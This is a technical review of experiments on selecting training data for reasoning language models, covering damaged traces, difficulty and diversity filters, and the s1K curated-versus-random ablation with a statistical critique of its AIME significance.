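Because wrong final answers did so little harm, Li and colleagues damaged their 4,618 correct traces in other ways to find out what makes a trace useful. In some versions, they changed the content of individual steps by replacing digits at random or removing sentences with words such as "wait" and "but". In others, they had a Llama model divide each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or inserted others that broke the line of reasoning. They left the worked solution that followed each trace unchanged. The table gives average scores on the same four tests, where undamaged traces gave 66.3%.

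| Damage to the traces | Light (20% of digits or keywords, 33% of steps) | Heavy (50% of digits or keywords, 67% of steps) | Complete (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 64.5 | 64.2 | 2.7 |
| Keywords removed | 62.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps inserted | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Shuffling gives the clearest result because it keeps every step and changes only the order. Shuffling all the steps removed about 10 of the 12 points that the undamaged traces had added. Randomising half the digits lowered the average by only 2 points, and with 70% randomised it was still 62.0%, although the training text must have been full of false sums.

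The group's summary, that structure matters and content hardly does, is somewhat overstated. When every digit was random, the model scored almost nothing, presumably because it had learned to write arbitrary numbers. The smaller differences are also unreliable. Removing 20% of the keywords appeared to do more harm than removing 50% or all of them, which is hard to explain except as noise of about 3 points. The drops from heavy shuffling, deletion and insertion are much larger than that.

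The deletion results cast doubt on selection rules based on reasoning words, such as LIMO's keyword score. After training on traces with two-thirds of their steps missing, the model used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its average score was 53.5%, slightly below the starting model's. Training on traces with all the keywords removed gave a score of 63.0%. Keywords in the training traces are evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement, though they may still help identify good traces in an unaltered pool.

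Deleting every step still left a correct, fully explained solution in the training examples, but the model did worse than before training. Similarly, the short, orderly solutions at the bottom of LIMO's quality scale gave the poorest results. The deletion result suggests that they did so because they left out the search for an answer.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a subtler version of the same fault. When a teacher fails to solve a problem, dataset builders often show it the reference answer and ask for a trace that reaches it. The paper compares these traces with ones written without seeing the answer, keeping the teacher, problems and correctness filter the same. Training a strong model on its own answer-conditioned traces sharply lowered its accuracy. These traces work backwards from the known answer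 and often state it early. They all pass a check on the final answer, so a correctness filter does not remove them. People usually know the answer before they write up a solution, which may be one reason why human solutions make poor training traces.

More checking and backtracking isn't always better, however. Xiao and colleagues sorted the steps of existing traces into those that advance the solution and those that verify it, try another method or correct an error. For each step i of the second sort, they calculated

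importance(i) = log(perplexity of the answer without step i ÷ perplexity of the answer with all steps).

A step scores near zero or below if removing it leaves a model just as confident of the correct answer. The lowest-scoring steps were cut, except those that advance the solution, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was retrained on what remained. Pruning the 817-example LIMO set raised the score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 63.3% and made responses 15% shorter. Pruning s1K raised the score from 37.9% to 42.1%, and pruning the 800-example LIMO set raised it from 66.3% to 71.2%.

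Each AIME gain amounts to one or two questions. The group took the unpruned models from public repositories and trained only the pruned ones, so every comparison includes ordinary variation between training runs. Still, the models trained on the three pruned datasets did at least as well as the unpruned models on every test in the paper. Unlike Li's deletions, these did no harm, probably because they left the main argument intact. A good structure seems to need steps that follow from one another, and beyond some point extra verification only adds text.

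### Ranking a pool by structure

If structure is the part of quality that counts, ranking traces by structure ought to pick a better training set than chance does. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested exactly this in August 2026. They gave each Greek trace a score,

S = 0.40b + 0.25v + 0.25p + 0.10ℓ,

where b stands for signs of backtracking, v for signs of verification, p for the fraction of the trace in flowing prose instead of numbered lists, and ℓ for length. The score does separate different kinds of text. A public set of human explanations for commonsense questions averaged 0.27, and traces that a model wrote for the same questions averaged 0.68.

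The selected set contained the 15,607 highest-scoring traces from a pool of 62,562, and the control set contained 15,607 traces drawn uniformly at random from the same pool. The pre-registered prediction was that the selected set would beat the control by more than 2 points.

| Training traces | Mean structure score | Benchmark score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15,607 by structure | 0.836 | 69.5 |
| Random 15,607 | 0.587 | 69.0 |
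| All 62,562 | not given | 69.5 |

The selection gain was 0.5 points, so the prediction failed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that data selection "does nothing", but one run per arm is too few to establish that. Given the variation they measured between random seeds, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 100 training runs per arm. The experiment could easily have missed a real gain of several points, but probably not one as large as LIMO's 15 points.

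The training recipe may also have masked some of the effect. The results table counts "phase-1 rows", and the scores fall in the range of the paper's two-phase models, which are then trained on a second set of roughly 60,000 examples, mostly without traces. If the models in the table also went through a second phase, it could have masked much of the difference between two sets of traces.

The result conflicts with LIMO's less than it appears to, because the experiments compared very different ranges of quality. LIMO's lowest-quality solutions taught a model to answer in 230 tokens. Nearly all the traces in the Greek pool came from strong models that had solved the problem from scratch, and the builders had already removed those with wrong answers. Most of the benefit of quality was therefore already part of the pool effect before the traces were ranked.

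The models also had different amounts to learn. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 16.5% of AIME 2024, in short answers with little checking. The Qwen model in the Greek study was already a reasoning model that wrote about 1,000 words per trace. It scored 77.2% before training, higher than any of the 15 fine-tuned versions in the study's comparison of recipes, so better demonstrations of backtracking had little to add. The number of examples may matter too, since a random sample of 15,607 contains thousands of well-structured traces, while a set of 500 can tolerate far fewer poor ones.

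The evidence therefore supports replacing short write-ups with reasoning traces much more strongly than it supports ranking those traces against each other. Neither experiment takes a model that doesn't yet reason at length and compares training it on a few hundred top-ranked traces with training it on a random few hundred from the same teachers. The thousand-example papers make their claim about this untested case.

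## Selecting questions by difficulty and diversity

A team with a good teacher to write reasoning traces still has to choose which questions to send it. Most builders of small datasets look for questions that are hard and varied. Ye and colleagues expected challenging problems to produce longer and richer reasoning, and variety should keep a small set from teaching only one kind of problem. Both ideas are difficult to test. Hard questions usually get long traces, so comparing them with easy questions also compares long traces with short ones. Adding variety usually means adding sources, which differ in quality.

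### Measures of difficulty and diversity

Researchers measure difficulty in several ways, and only some of these take account of the model they are about to train.

| Measure of difficulty | Example | Relative to the starting model? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of a reference model | s1K excludes questions that either of two Qwen models solved | Partly: one of the two was the starting model |
| Success rate over many attempts | LIMO keeps questions that a model solved 1 to 3 times in 32 | No: the attempts came from a stronger Qwen model |
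| Length of a trace or response | s1K favours long traces by Gemini | No |
| A model's rating | GPT-4o-mini scores each question from 1 to 10 | No |
| A human label | The MATH dataset has five levels | No |
| Probability of a given response | The starting model assigns the teacher's answer a low probability | Yes |

A fixed difficulty label can become outdated as models improve. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 79.4% on MATH500 before Ye and colleagues fine-tuned it, so most of these competition problems were not hard for that model. Measuring difficulty relative to the starting model avoids this problem, but a set filtered against one model may be far too easy for the next.

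Diversity has at least four common measures.

- Subject labels: a person or a model assigns each question to a field, and the builder draws from many fields.
- Embedding clusters: an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The builder groups questions with similar embeddings and draws from every group.
- Number of sources: the builder counts the websites, competitions or datasets that supply the questions.
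- Number of distinct questions: this falls when a dataset contains duplicates, or several answers to the same question.

None of these takes account of the starting model, and they can easily disagree, since many sources may all cover the same subject.

### Three levels of difficulty in LIMO

Ye and colleagues tested difficulty with three sets of 500 questions:

- Simple-500, from levels 1 and 2 of the MATH dataset
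- Complex-500, from levels 3 to 5 of the same dataset
- Advanced-500, from past AIME papers

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions for all three question sets, and the group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set separately. The choice of questions changed the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, from about 35.5% with the easy set to 51.5% with Advanced-500, the highest of the three.

The untrained model scored 16.5%. Training on five hundred easy questions raised the score by about 19 points, more than half of the 35 points gained from the AIME questions. The starting model could probably solve most of the easy questions already, so it probably learned little new mathematics from them. It more likely learned to work at length and check its steps, as R1 does. Harder questions added up to 16 points more, but reporting only that difference leaves out the larger gain from training on easy questions.

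The spread is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The group averaged four attempts at each of the 30 AIME questions. If single attempts vary as much as Hochlehnert and colleagues found, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 4 to 11 points, before counting variation between training runs.

It is much less clear that difficulty caused the spread, because solution length and similarity to the test changed along with it. When the group tested various models on the three sets, accuracy fell and solutions grew longer from Simple to Advanced. The model trained on Advanced-500 therefore almost certainly saw many more tokens, even though the sets had equal numbers of examples. The Advanced-500 questions also come from the same competition as the test and share its style and whole-number answers.

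Ye and colleagues point out that the model trained on Advanced-500 also reached 91.2% on MATH500, although its training set contained no questions from the MATH dataset. This counts against the idea that it learned only the conventions of AIME. But MATH is also competition mathematics with short answers that a program can check, and training on R1's traces for almost any questions might have raised that score. To tell these explanations apart, one could train on equally hard questions from an unrelated competition, and on easy questions for which R1 wrote long traces.

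### Where the questions come from

OpenThoughts, a project that builds open datasets for training reasoning models, has tested question selection on a much larger scale. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) report more than 1,000 experiments, each changing one step of their procedure and keeping the others fixed. They kept the best option at each step before moving on to the next. Each run used 31,600 examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning traces, except in experiments on the choice of teacher model. The main score averages eight tests, three in mathematics, three in programming and two in science.

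The first step compared question sources. R1 wrote new answers even when a source already included them, so the runs differed mainly in their questions.

| Subject | Sources tried | Best source | Score (%) | Worst source | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 27 | Code Golf, a Stack Exchange site for very short programs | 38.8 | A set of database-query questions | 21.6 |
| Mathematics | 21 | OpenMath-2-Math, questions by a language model | 38.1 | Lap1official/Math, undocumented | 24.4 |
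| Science | 14 | Physics questions from Stack Exchange | 34.3 | A biology dataset, undocumented | 21.9 |

Fine-tuning on the worst source in each subject lowered the model's average score on the eight tests by 7 to 10 points from its starting 31.2%, even with traces from a very strong teacher. LIMO's easy questions did not lower scores this way, so low difficulty alone may not explain the drop. Some of the worst sources may be narrow as well as easy. Small sources were also at a disadvantage because the group repeated their questions to fill the 31,600 places, and the worst science source has only about 22,000 questions.

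A large gap is expected between the best and worst of 27 sources. The top three sources in each subject were within 2 points of one another, and Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern in what made a source good. On the mathematics tests, OpenMath-2-Math averaged 58.8% and the human-written problems in NuminaMath 58.5%. Avoiding bad sources seems to matter far more than choosing among good ones.

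The effect of the source is part of the pool effect, so a random control from the same source shares it.

### Filtering questions within a source

Guha and colleagues then compared ways of picking questions from the winning sources, with random selection among them. This is a direct measurement of selection gain, though with about thirty times as many examples as s1K or LIMO. For each subject they tried 13 filters of five kinds:

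- A difficulty rating, for which GPT-4o-mini scores each question from 1 to 10 against a rubric for contest problems, and the hardest stay.
- Response length, for which a model answers each question directly, and the questions with the longest answers stay.
- A similarity rating, for which GPT-4o-mini scores from 1 to 100 how closely a question resembles a few good examples and differs from a few bad ones. The bad examples include "Is sodium hydroxide (NaOH) an acid or base?"
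- fastText, a small classifier that learns from words and word pairs to tell good sources from bad ones.
- Embedding similarity, which is the question's average similarity to good questions minus its average similarity to bad ones.

The table gives the four best filters for each subject, again as averages over all eight tests.

| Filter | Mathematics questions (%) | Code questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
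| Longest responses by GPT-4.1-mini | 41.9 | – |
| Longest responses by GPT-4.1-nano | 39.4 | 42.2 |
| Longest responses by GPT-4o-mini | – | 40.8 |
| Difficulty rating | – | 43.0 |
| Similarity rating | 36.3 | 41.6 |
| fastText | 35.6 | – |

According to the paper, the best filter beat random selection by 4 points for mathematics and 6 for code. The runs in the earlier steps also used random questions from the same sources, so they can serve as a second baseline. Compared with those runs, the gain is similar for mathematics, at 3.8 points, but only 1.7 points for code. The runs may have combined the two code sources in different proportions, but the measured gain evidently still depends a lot on which random run is the baseline. The filter was also the best of 13 on the same tests that the paper uses to report its gain, so its score is probably partly due to luck.

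Many filters may not have helped. For mathematics, selecting questions by the similarity rating or the best fastText classifier gave a lower score than the earlier run with random questions, which reached 38.1%.

The results also separate answer length from rated difficulty, which LIMO's three sets could not do. For code, filtering by length and filtering by rated difficulty worked about equally well. For mathematics, the difficulty rating was not in the top four, so it trailed the best length filter by at least 6 points. GPT-4o-mini may rate mathematical difficulty poorly, or questions that call for long answers may help because the answers are long, whether or not the questions are hard. The length filter measures GPT-4.1-mini's answers rather than R1's, but a question that needs a long answer from one model usually needs one from another.

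Filtering the answers was less useful. The group generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and sampled 31,600 of what remained. For mathematics, training on a random half gave 41.6%, and no filter beat it. Having a GPT model verify the answers gave 40.0%, in line with the small effect of wrong answers in other experiments. Some filters did slightly better for code and science, but in every subject keeping all the answers worked about as well as the best filter. In an earlier version of *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) attribute the largest gains to question sources, question filters and the choice of teacher.

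### Difficulty relative to the starting model

If difficulty depends on the learner, the best level of difficulty may do so too. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, tested this with answers instead of questions. Two teachers, Qwen2.5-72B and Google's Gemma-3-27B, answered the 12,000 problems in a version of the MATH dataset. For each problem, the researchers computed

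π(y | x) = the probability that the starting model assigns to answer y, given question x.

One training set contains the most probable answer to every question, and the other contains the least probable. GRAPE, an earlier selection method, uses the most probable answers, on the theory that a model learns best from text similar to what it would write itself. There is also a long tradition in machine learning of doing the opposite, because a model learns little from examples it already predicts well.

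The researchers trained five models and tested them on ten benchmarks, nearly all in mathematics. The table gives the average advantage, in points, of the high-probability answers. A negative number means the low-probability answers did better.

| Starting model | Best within one epoch | Best within five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.1 | 2.5 |
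| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | −1.5 |

After one pass over the data, training on answers close to the model's own gave better results for all five models. This advantage shrank with longer training and disappeared for the two largest models. Low-probability answers gave better results on six of the ten tests for the 7-billion-parameter model and on nine for the 8-billion-parameter one. The smallest model did poorly with low-probability answers. In one example, it repeated the question and then wrote the same wrong answer over and over.

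Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which the teacher and the student are linear classifiers. Let w₀ be the student's weights before training and w* the teacher's. After long training, the student's weights become

ŵ = w₀ + P(w* − w₀),

where P keeps only the part of the gap between student and teacher that the training data reveal. For a small student, P also drops whatever the student cannot represent. Unfamiliar answers reveal more of the gap, but a small student can use less of what they reveal. A linear classifier is a very rough stand-in for a language model, so this illustrates the explanation without doing much to confirm it.

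The shrinking advantage is better supported than the reversal. The averages for the two largest models differ by only 1.0 and 1.5 points after five epochs, and every score is the best of 20 checkpoints, chosen separately for each test. The five models also differ in more than size, since the 7-billion-parameter model specialises in mathematics and two of the others belong to a newer generation. Under the selection rule as the paper writes it, each added token lowers an answer's probability, so the rule may favour short answers, and length could again account for part of the result. The experiment had no random arm, so it compares two opposite rules without testing whether either beats random selection.

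For LIMO, Ye and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs. Hard questions should help a model that large when it is trained for that long, which fits the advantage of Advanced-500. The same questions probably would not give the same advantage to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for a single epoch. These expectations extrapolate from results on models of 8 billion parameters or less, trained on ordinary worked solutions rather than long reasoning traces.

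### Variety of prompts in LIMA

In the earliest of the thousand-example projects, Zhou and colleagues tested diversity with a single comparison. Using the setup from their quality test, they trained one model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 wikiHow articles. They considered the responses in both sets excellent, but the Stack Exchange prompts varied widely, while the wikiHow prompts were all "how to" questions. GPT-3.5 rated the model trained on Stack Exchange significantly more helpful.

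Zhou and colleagues warn that using two sources may bring in other differences. In the main LIMA set, wikiHow responses are more than three times as long as Stack Exchange responses, while wikiHow prompts average 12 tokens and Stack Exchange prompts about 118. A model trained only on wikiHow may answer every request with a long instructional article, and a grader might well dislike that even if the training questions had been more varied. Since wikiHow covers many subjects, the experiment tests variety in kinds of request more than breadth of topic. Comparing "how to" questions alone with questions of every kind, all from Stack Exchange, would have removed most of these differences.

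Another part of the same paper gives better evidence for variety. None of the 1,000 LIMA examples has more than one exchange, and the 65-billion-parameter model trained on them often lost track of the conversation in longer chats. Training it again from scratch with 30 longer conversations added raised the share of excellent responses from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 responses to 1 in 46. The test covered only ten conversations, but the improvement is very large for 3% more examples. By contrast, using 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples had brought no improvement. Variety seems to matter most when a training set lacks a whole kind of task that the model will face.

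### Mixing sources

Guha and colleagues tested diversity by drawing the same total of 31,600 questions from more sources. They ranked the sources by their earlier scores, took the top N and chose an equal number of questions at random from each. These are the results for code.

| Number of code sources | Average over eight tests (%) | Programming tests only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 23.1 |
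| 2 | 41.3 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 24.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 21.8 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 20.8 |

Going from two sources to 16 lowered the score by about 5 points. One or two sources also did best in mathematics and science. The group concludes that source quality helps more than the diversity gained by mixing sources.

That is good advice for choosing data, but the experiment is a weaker test of diversity because every source the group added ranked below those already in the mixture. A fairer test would compare the mixture's score with the average score of the same sources used alone. If 16 sources average 33% separately and score 36% together, mixing helped, even though the best source alone would have scored higher.

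Only the two-source mixture allows something close to that comparison. Its sources scored 38.8% and 38.4% separately and 41.3% together, so more variety came with a higher score while quality stayed roughly constant. Part of this small gain may be noise, though. The best single source scored 38.8% in the first experiment and 39.9% in this one, apparently with the same recipe and a new sample of questions, and its average on the mathematics tests changed by 3.6 points.

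All this mixing was within one subject, but the same experiments also give a reason to include several. Training on the best mathematics source lowered the starting model's average on the three programming tests from 17.3% to 12.4%, while it raised the science average from 29.3% to 45.6%. The final OpenThoughts dataset combines all three subjects.

### Several answers to the same question

A sharper way to test diversity is to reduce the number of distinct questions without changing their source. Guha and colleagues had R1 answer each question once, four times or 16 times and kept the total at 31,600 examples, so 16 answers each left about 1,975 distinct questions. They combined this with three ways of handling duplicate questions in the source. The table gives the averages for science questions.

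| Duplicates removed from the source | 1 answer each | 4 answers each | 16 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact copies | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Exact and near copies | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

Cutting the number of distinct questions by a factor of 16 did not hurt results in any row. Removing duplicates, which should make the questions more varied, did not consistently help. For mathematics, four answers per question did best and 16 came second. For code, the differences were small. One answer per question without removing duplicates scored only 0.7 points below an option with several answers per question and exact duplicates removed.

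These results fit better with the view that the model mainly learns a way of working, which it can pick up from repeated attempts at the same problems, than with the idea that each new question teaches something the others do not. The experiment doesn't test breadth of subject, because 1,975 random questions from a source still cover nearly all of its topics. It also replaces one kind of variety with another, since R1's 16 attempts may solve a problem in different ways. The model still trained on 31,600 traces, so the result is not evidence that 1,975 questions with one answer each would have done as well.

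Muennighoff and colleagues tried to isolate the effects of diversity and length at the scale of a thousand examples, which neither OpenThoughts nor LIMO does. They trained on one set of 1,000 examples chosen only for diversity, another chosen only for long traces, and a third chosen at random.

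## The s1 test of curated against random examples

Besides these three sets, Muennighoff and colleagues trained on s1K itself and on the whole pool of 59,029 examples. Every run started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and used the same training settings, except for a larger batch size on the full pool. Yang (2026), a member of the group, reprints the results in the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*.

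| Training set | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1K-random | 36.7 (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| 1K-diverse | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| 1K-longest | 33.3 (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| 59K-full | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |

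The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the difference from s1K, in percentage points. The random subset scored lower than s1K by 13.3 points on AIME, 2.4 on MATH500 and 5.6 on GPQA. These differences are the selection gains. Only the AIME interval excludes zero. Yang writes that random selection "performs much worse than s1K across all benchmarks", which is too strong for MATH500 and GPQA.

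Muennighoff and colleagues describe the drop in AIME score from choosing examples at random, by length alone or by diversity alone as "around −30%", which is roughly right as a relative change. The three sets average 32.2%, which is 17.8 points, or 36%, below s1K's 50.0%. The random subset scores 13.3 points, or 27%, below s1K. However, the paper's confidence intervals use percent signs for percentage points, and anyone who reads "−30%" that way would put the alternatives at about 20%, below the 26.7% that the model scored before fine-tuning.

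### What each set had already been through

All five sets draw on the same chosen sources and Gemini traces, and differ only in what happened next.

| Training set | Drops questions that Qwen models solved? | How the group chose the examples |
|---|---|---|
| s1K | Yes, though perhaps not for the 384 from favoured sources | 384 by source; the rest by domain, with a strong preference for long traces |
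| 1K-random | No | By chance |
| 1K-diverse | No | By chance, with equal weight for each domain |
| 1K-longest | Apparently not | The 1,000 longest traces |
| 59K-full | No | Everything |

Yang labels the random subset "Only Quality", which suggests that the group drew it after removing failed requests and badly formatted questions, though his description mentions only that Gemini's traces already existed. Whether they drew it before or after those two steps can't matter much, because the steps removed only a small part of the pool.

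The selection gain therefore measures the effect of the difficulty filter, the draw by domain and length, and the examples from favoured sources. It doesn't include the effect of the earlier choice of sources or the use of Gemini's traces, because the random subset benefits from both. No run used a random thousand examples from outside the chosen sources, or a random thousand with the original solutions, so we can't tell how much those earlier decisions contributed.

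Past AIME papers supplied 890 questions to the pool and GPQA supplied 348, so a random subset of 1,000 would contain about 15 AIME questions and 6 from GPQA. It would also contain about 17 crossword puzzles and 40 questions from standardised tests such as the SAT. By contrast, 384 of the examples in s1K came from AIME, GPQA and MATH.

### Splitting the improvement

Adding the starting model's scores makes it possible to divide each improvement into a pool effect and a selection gain.

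| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (%) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1K-random (%) | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| s1K (%) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Pool effect (points) | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Selection gain (points) | 13.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Selection's share of the total | 57% | 27% | 65% |

The choice of examples accounts for somewhat more than half of the improvement on AIME and slightly more than a quarter on MATH500. The rest comes from training on any thousand examples from the pool.

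Part of the contrast arises because scores on MATH500 had less room to rise. Selection removed about a quarter of the random model's errors on MATH500 and about a fifth on AIME, so by this measure it helped about equally on the two tests. The pool effect still differed greatly, removing 41% of the starting model's errors on MATH500 and 14% on AIME.

The split combines two tables because the starting model appears only in the main results, and the tables report slightly different scores for the model trained on s1K. In the main results, Yang gives that model 92.6% on MATH500 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. Its scores in the ablation are 93.0% and 57.6%. The gaps amount to two questions out of 500 and four out of 198, so the two tables must come from separate evaluation runs or slightly different settings. The selection gain would be 2.0 points on MATH500 and 7.6 on GPQA if calculated with the main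 table's figures.

One known difference in settings is budget forcing, which cuts a model's thinking short or prolongs it by adding the word "Wait". Muennighoff and colleagues report that it raised their AIME score from 50% to 57%. The split should use the 50% score, because the random model was tested without budget forcing and using 57% would count the effect of budget forcing as part of the selection gain.

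The starting score is even less certain. Ye and colleagues measured the same Qwen model at 16.5% on AIME 2024, about 10 points below the figure used here. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, the pool effect on AIME doubles to about 20 points and selection's share falls to 40%. The selection gain doesn't depend on the starting score.

An unlucky random draw would make the pool effect look too small and the selection gain too large by the same amount. If training on a typical random thousand examples gave 13 correct AIME answers instead of 11, the pool effect would be five questions and the selection gain two, with the total still seven.

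### Diversity alone and length alone

Selecting only for diversity or only for trace length did no better on AIME than random selection. The diverse set scored 26.7%, the same as the starting model, and the set with the longest traces scored 33.3%, one question fewer than the random subset. Yang concludes that only the combination of quality, difficulty and diversity works. But s1K also uses a filter based on Qwen's failures and includes 384 examples from favoured sources, and the group never removed either of these while keeping everything else. The benefit may therefore come from one of them.

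The subjects covered by the sets suggest that the favoured sources may have helped s1K on AIME, which mostly tests algebra, geometry, number theory and counting. The diverse set draws equally from about 50 domains, or roughly 20 examples from each, so geometry, number theory and combinatorics would fill about 60 places. In s1K they fill 282. The draw by domain would account for only about 36 of those, so most of the others must have come from the favoured sources.

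The diverse set may therefore have scored badly on AIME because it contained little competition mathematics, not because variety is harmful. Its other results fit this explanation. It beat the random subset by 2.6 points on GPQA, which covers the sciences, and by 0.6 points on MATH500. The longest traces did best on GPQA, at 59.6%, which may reflect the amount of text more than the difficulty of the questions.

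### Four questions out of thirty

Every AIME score in the ablation is a multiple of 1/30, so each model presumably answered each of the 30 questions once. The model trained on s1K got 15 right and the one trained on random examples got 11, so the gain from selection was four questions. The starting model got 8 right.

A sign test shows how surprising such a gap would be if the two models were equally good. It uses only the questions on which they differ and treats each as a coin toss, since either model would be equally likely to be the one that got it right. Suppose the random model lost four questions that the s1K model solved and gained none. The chance that four tosses all land the same way is

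p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

Researchers usually call a result significant only if p is below 0.05. This case is also the most favourable to selection that the two scores allow. If the random model had lost five questions and gained one, p would be 0.22.

Yet the confidence interval for the same comparison, −26.7 to −3.3, excludes zero. The group calculated it with a paired bootstrap. They drew 30 questions at random from the 30 on the test, allowing repeats, and compared the two models on that sample. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

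If the random model gained no questions, no sample can ever favour it. The two models tie only in samples that happen to miss all four of the lost questions, and the probability of that is

(26/30)³⁰ ≈ 0.014.

The interval excludes zero because 1.4% is less than the 2.5% cut off at that end. The same calculation gives an interval of −26.7 to −3.3, which matches the published one exactly. If five questions had been lost and one gained, the interval would have reached zero, so the actual result was almost certainly four lost and none gained.

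The bootstrap assumes that the 30 questions perfectly represent all the questions the models might face. Since the random model did not beat the curated one on any of the 30, the bootstrap also assumes that it never would. Four differing answers are far too few to establish that. The conclusion is also fragile, because if the random model had lost on three questions instead of four, 4.2% of samples would be ties and the interval would include zero.

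For the diverse set, the published interval matches seven questions lost and none gained. The sign test gives p = 0.016, which is much stronger evidence that the model trained on this set is worse than the s1K model on AIME.

*PRISM* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI agents, reports such comparisons in a better way. For each ablation, it gives the bootstrap interval and a p-value from a variant of the sign test. It also gives the number of questions that only one version got right, for each version, so readers can see how many answers a difference rests on. In one ablation, each version was right on 43 of 1,540 questions that the other got wrong. The same test gives p = 0.06 for the four AIME questions.

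The other two tests add to the case for s1K. Their intervals imply that, compared with the s1K model, the random model lost roughly 25 questions and gained 13 on MATH500 (p ≈ 0.07), and lost about 35 and gained 24 on GPQA Diamond (p ≈ 0.19). Pooling all three tests gives p of about 0.01, which is better evidence than the AIME gap alone that the two trained models differ in ability. They probably do, but the claim about curation is about two ways of choosing examples, and these tests compare only one model trained on s1K with one trained on a particular random thousand.

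### Variation that resampling questions can't measure

A bootstrap over questions treats the recorded answers as fixed, so it can't show how the results would change if the group asked the same questions again, retrained the models, or drew another random thousand examples. *Learning Temporal Evidence Selection for Video Anomaly Understanding* (2026) likewise notes that its paired bootstrap intervals "do not capture training-seed variance".

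Variation between answers matters most on a small test. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores of 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% for the same Qwen model under three random seeds. These scores span 4.6 points even though each is an average over eight attempts per question. Averaged over four competitions, the scores were 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%, a span of 1.3 points, so using more questions steadies the result.

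Hochlehnert and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single run at 5 to 15 points, but the upper end can't be right for AIME if the answers to different questions are independent. A score on 30 questions then has a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, when the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Their largest figure probably describes the spread between the best and worst runs. In their main results, most models have standard deviations of 2 to 7 points on AIME 2024. If two models each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between single runs of each has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the 13.3-point gap is a little under twice that.

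The s1 group may have avoided some of this noise by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable next token. Hochlehnert and colleagues list that setting for the group's follow-up models. But *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that large models can give different outputs even at temperature zero, and so calls comparisons of accuracy on 30 AIME questions questionable. Tiny numerical differences between computers can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of a long trace may then differ. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical evaluations on five computing clusters, AIME scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another.

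Retraining also adds variation. Scores varied more between Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek training runs than with any change they tested to the data or recipe. The length and language of the traces barely changed between runs, so the models had learned the same style but still scored differently. The variation may not be as large for s1, which used a conventional model. Theirs was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and they leave open whether this makes results less stable.

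Muennighoff and colleagues drew the random sample only once. Another thousand examples from the same pool might contain 10 AIME questions or 20, and more or fewer of the traces in which Gemini made mistakes.

The test questions may also have influenced the recipe. The group excluded AIME questions from 2022 and 2023 from the pool because it had used "these 90 questions" during development. Two years of AIME contain only 60 questions, so the 90 probably include AIME 2024. If so, the group could see its main test results while settling on a procedure for s1K, and the random subset could not benefit in the same way. The comparison would then attribute any resulting advantage to example selection.

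### What an independent re-evaluation confirms

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested one model from the s1 project, s1.1-7B, under standard conditions, with ten runs for each AIME and three for the larger tests. This smaller Qwen model was trained on a version of s1K with traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Starting model (%) | s1.1-7B (%) | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 6.7 |
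| AIME 2025 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 21.0 ± 5.5 | 13.7 |
| MATH500 | 77.1 ± 1.2 | 80.8 ± 0.6 | 3.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 ± 1.0 | 48.2 ± 1.4 | 9.5 |

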